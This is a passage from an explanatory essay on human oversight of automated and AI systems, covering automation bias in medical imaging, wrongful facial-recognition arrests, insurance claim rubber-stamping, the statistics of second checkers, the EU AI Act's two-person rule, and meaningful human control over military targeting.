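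Some of the clearest gains are in medicine. Hassan and colleagues (2023) combined 21 randomised trials of software that marks possible polyps on the video during a colonoscopy. With the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 44 percent of patients, compared with 36 percent without it. The doctor can examine each marked spot immediately, and a false alarm usually takes only a few seconds to dismiss.

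*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* reports that emergency specialists' results in subtle cases of collapsed lung improved by 42.6 percentage points with AI help. It also notes that junior doctors tend to gain most from correct alerts and suffer most from incorrect ones, which makes sense if they are the most likely to follow the alerts.

AI can also direct attention usefully. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes a study in which radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI and spent more of their time looking at suspicious areas. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, and AI made no significant difference to their reading time of about 30 seconds. These findings are compatible with the Nottingham results, because the Nottingham team was studying the tool's mistakes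 and had filled nearly half its test with them. A tool that is usually right can improve a radiologist's average accuracy while making her worse at the cases it gets wrong, as happened with the students and their gauges.

The experiments differ in several ways that affect how much people rely on wrong advice.

| Study | Who checked | How often the machine was wrong | When they saw its answer | Response to its errors |
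|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Students | 12 of 100 events | Before responding | Followed about 65% of wrong instructions |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Radiologists | 12 of the last 40 images | With the image | Rated 20% to 46% of these images correctly |
| Nottingham team | Screening readers | 28 of 60 cases | With the image | Found 39% of the cancers it missed |
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets and young civilians | About half the advice | After a first answer | Followed about 8% and 18% of wrong advice |

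People relied on the machine least when they had already committed to an answer, and a later section discusses committing first as a possible remedy. Expertise also matters, but only expertise in the task. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted these less on average than the correct ones. The same paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied much more on their own judgment. The dermatologists were specialists classifying images, whereas the nurses were judging short written cases and had less to check the advice against.

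The machines in these experiments were also wrong far more often than a good commercial product would be. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. A radiologist who has seen the software fail twice this year may be less alert than one who saw it fail 12 times this afternoon. For this reason, people may check less well at work than they did in the experiments. But people at work also know their patients and may be more careful when a mistake could kill someone.

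### Checking for discrimination

Some errors are hard to see in any single case, however good the evidence. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, an experiment with 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. Some used an AI designed to be fair, and others used one that discriminated.

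The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions, though the professionals' own biases still affected the outcome. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and many wanted guidance on when to overrule the system.

A loan officer who sees one applicant at a time may find nothing wrong with any refusal, even if the refusals are discriminatory overall. Finding the discrimination requires comparing many refusals, so checking for it is a job for an auditor with all the records.

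### Can people lose the skill they need?

The World Economic Forum article argues that overseeing a machine takes skill, that this skill takes practice, and that machines now do the work that used to provide the practice. In its example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing her own may lose the ability to notice what a contract has left out. The article offers no new evidence that this happens.

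Budzyń and colleagues (2025) published some of the first clinical evidence in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish centres began using AI to detect polyps at the end of 2021. Doctors then did some colonoscopies with AI and some without, depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

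Before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. The difference of six percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The researchers suggest that the doctors had become less focused or less motivated when working without AI.

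But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed at the same time. The centres had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. They also became much busier, doing 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Tired or hurried doctors find fewer polyps. The patients may have differed too, although the researchers adjusted for some patient characteristics.

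Another reason for caution is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of the AI-assisted examinations, also below the original 28.4 percent. Since AI normally raises detection, something else may have lowered it for everybody in the second period. Alternatively, the doctors may have lost so much skill that they found fewer adenomas even with the AI's help. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to use AI or not, and later tested both groups without it, could tell these explanations apart. Three months is also a short time, and the study doesn't show whether the doctors would recover with practice.

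### How a lead became an arrest

In October 2018 a man stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Michigan State Police ran a blurred image of him from the security video through facial recognition software, which compared it with about 49 million photographs. The software returned 243 candidates, and an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams was ninth on the list. An examiner decided it was the best match.

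The report to Detroit police said in capital letters that the match was an investigative lead only and not probable cause for an arrest. A detective then showed a line-up of six photographs, including Williams's, to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. She picked Williams. In January 2020 police arrested him in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. When detectives questioned him, he held the security image beside his face, and they could see it wasn't him.

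The software did the perceiving, and several people could have corrected it before the arrest. The examiner compared one poor image with another. The contractor compared the same video with a face that the software had selected because it resembled the man in the video, so her choice was not separate evidence. A line-up normally tests a suspicion that came from another source. If software has searched millions of faces for a lookalike, even an honest eyewitness may pick the lookalike for the same reason the software did. Asking where Williams was at the time of the theft would have been an independent check.

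The same thing happened to Porcha Woodruff in February 2023. Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking after facial recognition produced an eight-year-old photograph of her and the victim picked it from a photo line-up. She was eight months pregnant, but nobody had described the woman in the robbery as pregnant. In New York in 2025, police arrested Trevis Williams after a similar search and identification, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. His phone records placed him miles away.

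People later in the process sometimes don't know where an identification came from. Randal Quran Reid spent nearly a week in jail in Georgia in 2022 over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. The application for his arrest warrant cited a "credible source" and didn't mention facial recognition, so the judge asked to authorise the arrest didn't have the information that would have given them a reason to question the identification.

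These cases involve more than one police department. In January 2025 the *Washington Post* reported on 23 departments that had detailed records of facial recognition use. Fifteen of them had arrested people identified by the software despite having no independent evidence linking them to the crime. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". The *Post* knew of at least eight wrongful arrests nationwide. The rate of wrongful arrests per search is unknown, because departments often don't record their searches and a person who pleads guilty or has the charges dropped may never learn that software was involved. The searches also help police find people who did commit crimes.

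Detroit has since changed its rules twice. After Woodruff sued in 2023, the police chief said that officers could no longer put someone in a photo line-up based on facial recognition alone. In June 2024 the city settled with Robert Williams and agreed that police would not arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition result, or on a line-up that followed directly from one. Police now need independent evidence linking the person to the crime before the line-up. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks and to review earlier cases in which facial recognition had led to an arrest warrant. The evidence requirement goes further than a warning on the report because it specifies what detectives must do before holding a line-up.

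### About a second for each claim

Police looked at the photographs, but ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, were rejecting claims without opening the patients' files. A program called PXDX checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on Cigna's list of acceptable diagnoses for each test or treatment. If it wasn't, the program sent the claim to a company doctor, who could reject it along with many others at once. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting fifty rejections took about ten seconds.

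According to internal records that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Nobody can read a medical record in that time, so the doctors could have properly examined at most a small fraction of the claims.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PXDX was simple sorting technology and not AI, that it helped pay doctors faster for common, fairly cheap procedures, and that the reviews happened after treatment and so didn't deny anyone care. The last point matters, because a patient who receives an unexpected bill is in a better position than one who can't get an operation. But the reply doesn't show that the doctors exercised medical judgment, and if the decision only required matching codes, the program had already made it.

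The Cigna doctors were in the loop in the strict sense, had the training to judge the claims and could have opened the files. But they had neither the time nor a reason to look, and they would have learned about few of their mistakes. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected only about 5 percent of patients to appeal.

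## Does a second human checker reduce errors?

An organisation can add a second reviewer when one lets mistakes through, as the Cigna doctors probably did, but it has to decide in advance what happens when the two disagree. It can act only if both approve, or if either does. Requiring both approvals leads to fewer wrong actions but blocks more right ones, and requiring only one has the opposite effect.

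### Both must approve, or either may

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz model economic organisations in which people judge projects imperfectly, sometimes rejecting good ones and accepting bad ones. In a "hierarchy", a project needs approval from one office and then from a higher one. In a "polyarchy", a project that one office rejects can go to another, so it needs only one approval. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy, but it also rejects more good ones.

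Suppose each checker wrongly approves 10 percent of bad cases and wrongly refuses 10 percent of good ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Bad cases approved | Good cases refused |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 10% | 10% |
| Two checkers, both must approve | 1% | 19% |
| Two checkers, either may approve | 19% | 1% |
| Three checkers, majority decides | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Both checkers approve a bad case 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Both approve a good case 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so at least one of them refuses it the other 19 percent of the time.

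The better rule depends on how common the bad cases are and how much harm each mistake does. If a bank receives 1,000 payment requests and 100 are fraudulent, one checker lets 10 frauds through and blocks 90 honest payments. Requiring two approvals lets only 1 fraud through but blocks 171 honest payments. Even before counting the second checker's pay, stopping nine more frauds is worth blocking 81 more honest payments only if a fraud costs the bank more than nine times as much as a wrongly blocked payment. A missile launch requires two officers because a wrongful launch would be catastrophic.

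A third checker can reduce both kinds of mistake. In a later paper, *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz weigh the gains from more evaluation against its cost, and work out how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree. If the third checker settles only the disagreements between the first two, the result is the same as a majority vote of three, but with these numbers she sees only 18 percent of cases.

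### When both make the same mistake

The 1 percent figure holds only if the two checkers' mistakes are unrelated. If each is wrong with probability *p*, and *r* is the correlation between their mistakes, both are wrong with probability *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 10 percent and *r* at 0.5, that is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5 percent. The second checker then stops fewer than half of the first one's wrongful approvals, instead of nine out of ten, and she would stop none if *r* were 1.

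Correlation also reduces the number of good cases the second checker wrongly refuses. If *r* is 0.5 for good cases too, the two checkers together refuse 14.5 percent of them instead of 19. Adding the second checker would then stop 4.5 more frauds and block about 40 more honest payments. The bank would block as many honest payments per extra fraud stopped as before, but it would pay the same salary to stop half as many extra frauds.

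Two people who read the same machine's output can easily make correlated mistakes, even if they never speak to each other. Suppose the software wrongly clears one in ten bad cases, and both checkers see its verdict. Each checker wrongly approves 3 percent of the bad cases the software catches and 73 percent of those it clears, or 10 percent of bad cases overall. Both checkers are wrong in 5.4 percent of bad cases, a correlation of about 0.5, and nearly all of these shared mistakes occur in cases the software got wrong.

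The second checker is therefore very good at catching slips unrelated to the software, such as a moment's inattention. When the software is right, she cuts wrongful approvals from 3 percent to less than 0.1 percent, but when it is wrong, she cuts them only from 73 percent to 53 percent.

Hard cases have a similar effect without any software. A blurred photograph or a tumour hidden by dense tissue will mislead most people who look at it.

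### Two students in the simulator

In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) tested whether a second person protects a crew against a faulty automated aid. They found that pairs of students were as likely as students working alone to miss events the aid hadn't announced and to follow its wrong instructions.

Skitka's report to NASA details what appears to be the same experiment. Forty-eight students flew the simulator alone and 96 flew it in pairs. In each pair, a "pilot" worked the joystick and pressed all the buttons, while a "co-pilot" helped watch the gauges and the map. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The researchers told both students that they were responsible for noticing events. On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions,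 and a second person made no significant difference to either figure.

Independent watchers should have done much better. If one student misses about 31 percent of unannounced events, two watching independently should both miss an event less than 10 percent of the time, or about 0.6 of six events. An experiment of this size would probably have detected an improvement that large, but might not have detected a small one.

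The task made it unlikely that the two students would check independently. Both watched the same screen and saw the same messages from the aid. The co-pilot was also busy with arithmetic, and when a gauge went into the red, he had ten seconds to notice it and tell the pilot before it reset itself. The result is therefore stronger evidence against adding a busy colleague at the same display than against adding someone with separate information and no other task.

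Skitka had reason to expect either outcome, because being in a group can make people try harder or leave the work to others. In an earlier experiment she cites, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. A companion study at NASA with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

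### How more guards can mean less security

After the September 2001 attacks, American officials rushed to add guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. He argued that people who manage guards can go wrong if they reason like engineers, who add spare components to a machine so that one can take over when another fails.

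He gave three reasons. The first is a *common-mode error*, a single fault that disables everything at once. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains this with Sagan's example of aircraft engines. A spare engine helps if another stops, but each additional engine could also catch fire and bring down the aircraft. Similarly, each new guard could be an insider who helps the attackers. The second reason is *social shirking*, in which each guard relaxes because he expects the others to deal with any trouble. The third is *overcompensation*, in which an organisation that feels safer takes greater risks.

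Shirking is the most direct threat to the benefit of a second checker. A clerk who knows that a colleague will review her work may check it less closely, and the colleague may assume that she has already checked it. If one attentive person misses 10 percent of bad cases, two checkers whose mistakes are independent do worse than that person only when each misses more than about 32 percent. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold falls to about 17 percent.

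Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, replied to Sagan in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). Sagan's example of shirking used a guard who is 75 percent effective alone, and assumed that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried milder reductions of 15 percent or 5 percent of the current value for each additional guard. The table shows the chance that at least one guard does his job under each assumption.

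| Guards | Minus 15 points each | Times 0.85 each | Times 0.95 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The second guard helps in all three versions, and under Sagan's assumption the decline starts with the third guard. But the figures are only illustrations, and Bunn pointed out that nobody had published data on how strong these effects are. In Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation, common-mode errors could make added guards reduce security, and shirking made this worse, but these results also depend on the simulation's assumptions.

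Bunn also noted that a larger guard force can protect itself against an insider because it can assign two people to every critical task. If one guard is a traitor, a force of five facing three attackers is in serious trouble, but a force of twenty probably isn't. He suggested using data from mock attacks, in which guards fight off intruders with harmless weapons. These exercises would probably understate shirking, since guards who know they are in an exercise are unlikely to leave the work to others. An employer that tests its second checkers should expect the same problem.

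### Two radiologists, one mammogram

Breast screening offers much better evidence, because programmes in many European countries have two radiologists examine each mammogram, a practice called double reading. If the two disagree about whether to recall a woman for more tests, the decision usually goes to a third reader or a meeting. The United States normally uses one reader.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* measures what a second reader added in 99,013 examinations when they didn't know the first reader's verdict. The first readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer. The second reading therefore found 13 percent more cancers, with about 6.5 false alarms for each one, compared with 3.8 for each cancer the first readers found. We would expect this pattern from Sah and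 Stiglitz's polyarchy, since a recall by either reader counts.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023), cite a meta-analysis with a lower estimate, in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or about one per 2,300 extra readings. The benefit of finding each extra cancer is also uncertain. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* describes English data in which the cancers that only the second reader found were smaller and less aggressive. Some of these may be dangerous cancers caught early, but others might never have harmed the woman.

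A third reader helps reduce false alarms. In the same English data, double reading with a third person to settle disagreements found more cancers than a single reader would have and recalled fewer women. A majority of three likewise reduces both kinds of mistake in the table of rules.

Screening programmes don't always keep the two readings independent. In Britain, the software lets the second reader look up the first reader's opinion, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. In the earlier studies it reviews, blinded readers recalled more women and found more cancers than readers who could see the first verdict. We would expect this if seeing the first verdict makes the second reader's mistakes more like the first reader's. European guidelines used to recommend blinding, but the latest version makes no recommendation about it for routine screening.

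### The Swedish trial: one reader or two?

Breast radiologists are scarce, and having two of them read every mammogram takes a lot of their time, even though most mammograms are normal. The MASAI trial in southern Sweden tested whether AI could identify which mammograms need a second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI.

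1. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9. Two read those that scored 10, which turned out to be 7.2 percent of the group.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program had also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were supposed to read the image first and turn on the marks afterwards.
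4. The radiologists had instructions to recall the women in roughly the highest-scoring 1 percent, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
5. A radiologist made every decision to recall or clear a woman, and could take a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of *interval cancers*. These are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers in each group.

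| | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening found 29 percent more cancers in the AI group, with almost the same number of false alarms and 44 percent fewer readings. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if its interval cancer rate was no more than 20 percent higher than with ordinary screening. The rate was 12 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the method passed. But the interval includes zero difference, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12 percent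 as a reduction caused by AI.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent with AI screening, counting cancers that appeared before the next screening as misses. This measure counts every cancer found as a success, including any that would never have caused harm. AI screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared before the next screening. Many of the additional cancers may have been early ones that ordinary screening would have found next time, and finding them sooner is a benefit. Most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and AI screening did not find more of the least aggressive form of very early cancer.

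### What MASAI shows about removing a reader

The trial is good evidence that a programme like the Swedish one can drop the second radiologist for more than nine mammograms in ten, if it also introduces this AI system. It doesn't show that the second radiologist was useless, because the AI's help may have more than made up for the missing reader. Radiologists in the AI group read most mammograms alone, but they had a risk score and, in some cases, marks on the image. To separate the two effects, a trial would also need a group with one reader and no AI, and another with two readers and AI.

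*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study suggesting that AI support improves cancer detection in a programme that normally uses one reader. With the support, detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women.

MASAI doesn't test removing both readers either, since a radiologist looked at every mammogram. The radiologists also rejected much of what the program flagged. They were told to recall nearly all the women in the highest-risk group but recalled only 38.9 percent. Hernström and colleagues credit this filtering with keeping false alarms low.

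If an AI triage program gives a cancer a low score, the mammogram loses its second reader, and the remaining reader's check is weaker because they have already seen the score. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87 to 90 percent of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10, so at least one in ten scored lower. A large increase in missed cancers from this cause would appear in the interval cancer figures, but they don't show one.

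The researchers deliberately influenced the radiologists, aiming for what they called a "beneficial bias" that would make them more suspicious of high-risk images and less suspicious of low-risk ones. This is sensible when the score is accurate, because a doubtful shadow is more likely to be cancer if the score is high. But it means the radiologist isn't an independent check on the program, and the good results depend on the quality of this particular program.

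In an earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI could send a case to a joint discussion even if neither of them had flagged it. One radiologist plus the AI found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists and, according to the GEMINI study's *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, recalled 4 percent fewer women. The AI as the only first reader found 2 percent fewer cancers than two radiologists, which was within the margin the researchers had set. Even in this version, radiologists evaluated the flagged cases together before recalling anyone.

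In MASAI's ordinary double reading, the second radiologist could see the first one's verdict, as is normal in that region. A blinded second reader might have found more cancers. Hernström and colleagues add that the trial used one AI product and one make of mammography machine, in a country that recalls few women. Most of the 16 radiologists were highly experienced, and those with two years' experience or less were not allowed to read alone. A programme with less experienced staff would take a greater risk by dropping the second reader.

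### Two people to confirm a face

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires a second human checker for one kind of machine perception, remote biometric identification. Such software identifies people by comparing their faces or other features with a database, usually at a distance and without their active involvement. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an organisation may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

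This both-must-approve rule suits cases where a false match does more harm than a missed one. Suppose a stadium uses such a system to find banned fans, assuming other laws permit it, and the system wrongly picks out 100 people in a season. If each checker wrongly confirms 10 percent of false matches, one checker would turn away 10 innocent people, two independent checkers would turn away 1, and two checkers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 would turn away 5 or 6. But the stadium would also admit some banned fans because one of the two checkers failed to recognise them.

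The law requires two people to verify a match, but it makes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. There is a case for this flexibility, because police looking for an abducted child may have only minutes to act and one trained officer on duty. But a false match in these settings can also lead to arrest or detention. A national law that exempted all police use would remove the second checker from many of the cases where a mistake does the most damage.

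The article doesn't define "separately". According to recital 73, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the two people may belong to the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and automatic logging of their separate verifications could be enough. An organisation could arguably comply by having two colleagues look at the same match on the same screen and click "confirm" one after the other. In a similar arrangement, Skitka's pairs did no better than students working alone.

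For the second check to add much, neither person should see the other's answer before recording her own, and a refusal by either should stop the action. Each should also compare the images before seeing the software's confidence score. Even then, both could make the same mistake about a lookalike, as the examiner and the security contractor in Detroit did with Robert Williams's photograph. It would be better to give one of them a different kind of evidence, such as the person's height or whereabouts.

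The evidence supports the idea behind Article 14(5) better than it supports a minimal version of it. In breast screening, a second trained reader can catch what the first one missed, especially without knowing the first one's answer. But radiologists look for tumours rather than compare faces, and the second reader mainly helps by finding more cancers, whereas Article 14(5) uses the second person to reject false matches.

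An organisation can measure how independent its two checkers are by mixing, for example, 1,000 known false matches into their normal work without telling them which ones are false. If each checker wrongly confirms 100 and their errors are independent, both should confirm about 10 of the same matches. If they both confirm 55 of the same matches, the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and the organisation should change what the second checker sees before it hires a third.

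## What does meaningful human control require in weapons?

The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so its rule that two people must confirm a facial recognition match doesn't apply when a program picks out a target for attack. The standard most often proposed for weapons is meaningful human control. Article 36, a small British campaign group, brought the phrase into the debate in April 2013 with a paper on the UK government's policy towards autonomous weapons. The paper called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. The group is named after a provision in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful.

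Diplomats were soon using the phrase at the UN in Geneva, where governments first met on autonomous weapons in May 2014. It was easy to support because nobody had said how much control was meaningful. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes tried to define it in a 2016 briefing for Article 36. They held that a machine shouldn't apply force without any human control, and that someone who presses a fire button in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control either. They asked for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for its user, a chance to intervene in time, and someone to hold accountable afterwards.

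### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, defined the phrase in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) by adapting a theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, a person controls an action if it comes from a mental process that responds to reasons and that she has made her own. For example, a driver controls her decision to drive if she would stay at home when the roads were icy, but not if she has a compulsion to drive whatever the weather.

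Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to a whole system of people, machines and procedures, and set two conditions.

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

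Suppose a program flags a warehouse as an enemy weapons store. A commander sees an image of the building, a confidence score of 92 percent and a button to approve the strike.

We can test for tracking by asking whether the outcome would change if the reasons changed. Suppose several families moved into the warehouse last week. If the program has no recent data and the commander sees only an old image, the strike goes ahead just as it would have without the families there. The system fails to track the most important fact, even though the commander would have refused the strike if he had known about them.

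The tracing condition requires one person to have enough of the necessary understanding, but that understanding can be split between people. The commander knows that he answers for the strike, but he may not know how often the program mislabels ordinary warehouses as weapons stores, or whether a score of 92 percent means that it is right 92 times in 100. The engineer who tested the program knows its error rate on the test images, but she may never have expected anyone to use it in a crowded city.

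| What the commander has | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| An old image, ten seconds, no knowledge of the program's errors | Fails | Fails |
| An old image, but thorough training in the program's errors | Fails | Holds |
| This morning's images and an hour to study them, but no training | Mostly holds | Doubtful |
| This morning's images, an hour and thorough training | Holds | Holds |

A trained commander who approves a strike based on an old image can fairly be blamed for it, but blaming the commander doesn't protect the families. Tracing without tracking mainly identifies someone to hold responsible afterwards.

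The conditions are matters of degree, and the definition doesn't say how many of the relevant facts a system must respond to or how well the responsible person must understand it. People also disagree about which reasons are relevant when a commander's aims, his government's aims and the law conflict. And a weapon could in principle meet both conditions even if nobody approved each attack, provided its designers did their work well and the commander who launched it understood it. Campaigners who want a person to decide on every attack therefore get only partial support from the best-known definition of their phrase.

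### Weapons that select targets and software that suggests them

In a 2012 definition reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the Pentagon described an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator." The Turkish news channel Anews explains that the person who switches it on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Such a weapon doesn't have to use AI. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by itself, entered service in 1980. A remotely flown drone isn't autonomous in this sense if its operator chooses the target and fires.

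Target-nomination software has no weapon of its own. The Maven Smart System, which US forces used in Iran, can list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by importance. According to Klare, it can also suggest which unit should attack and with what munitions, and a commander can order all this by clicking on a screen. After a strike, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The White House said US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, worries that human approval could become "a mere formality."

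Suppose an army uses the same recognition program in two systems. One is a drone that attacks whatever the program identifies as a target. The other sends each target to an officer, who has ten seconds to approve it. If he approves nearly all of them, the two systems will make nearly the same mistakes. But only the drone is an autonomous weapon, so a treaty on autonomous weapons could ban it without restricting the officer's system. The ordinary laws of war would still apply to both.

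If the officer only clicks to approve each target, a lawyer could argue that the program has in effect selected the targets. The army would reply that a human approved every one. Showing that the approvals meant little would require records of what the officer saw and how long he spent on each target, and armies seldom release such records.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Gaza. In 2023 and 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and Local Call on two systems that the Israeli military was using there. The Gospel recommended buildings to attack, and Lavender marked people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Citing six intelligence officers, Abraham reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. The officers said that about two weeks in, the army allowed them to rely on Lavender's lists after staff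 had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 percent correct. One officer said he spent around 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man.

If one name in ten was wrong across the whole list, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking the target's sex would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian. Nobody outside the military knows how many people on the list it attacked, or how many officers checked more carefully.

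The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. It also said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the military's own rules. The officers and the military disagree about how much checking took place, and outsiders would need the targeting records to settle it. But both say that a person was involved after the software produced its output and before the strike. Even on the officers' account, then, these were not autonomous weapons, and a treaty limited to such weapons might not have changed anything.

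### What the Pentagon's directive demands

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023 with changes that Human Rights Watch (2023) did not consider radical. It requires designers to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. This requirement covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets an operator has selected. Senior officials must review most proposed autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the forces receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive either review in cases of urgent military need, as Breaking Defense reported.

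The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. The directive also doesn't specify what level of judgment is appropriate. A commander could exercise judgment by deciding that a particular valley contains only enemy vehicles and releasing a weapon over it for one hour, but then have no control over which vehicle it hits. Because the directive is about weapon systems, it covers software that points out targets to the operator of a particular weapon but gives much less guidance on a planning program that serves a whole headquarters.

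The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version. The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system that acts while a person watches would satisfy that definition.

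In April the Pentagon approved separate guidance on how the armed forces choose targets, but did not release it. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported that, according to the guidance, a human initiates actions in current systems, while AI is expected to initiate them in future systems "with human monitoring." This would be a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. The guidance says that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, but it also warns against relying too heavily on AI and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war.

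A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the guidance, since the passage about AI initiating actions concerns the future. But the official was describing current practice, and because the directive doesn't require a human in the loop, the Pentagon could remove the human without breaking its own policy.

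### Promises about nuclear weapons

Governments have been more willing to make explicit promises about nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review said the United States would keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using them. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in a joint paper for that year's conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

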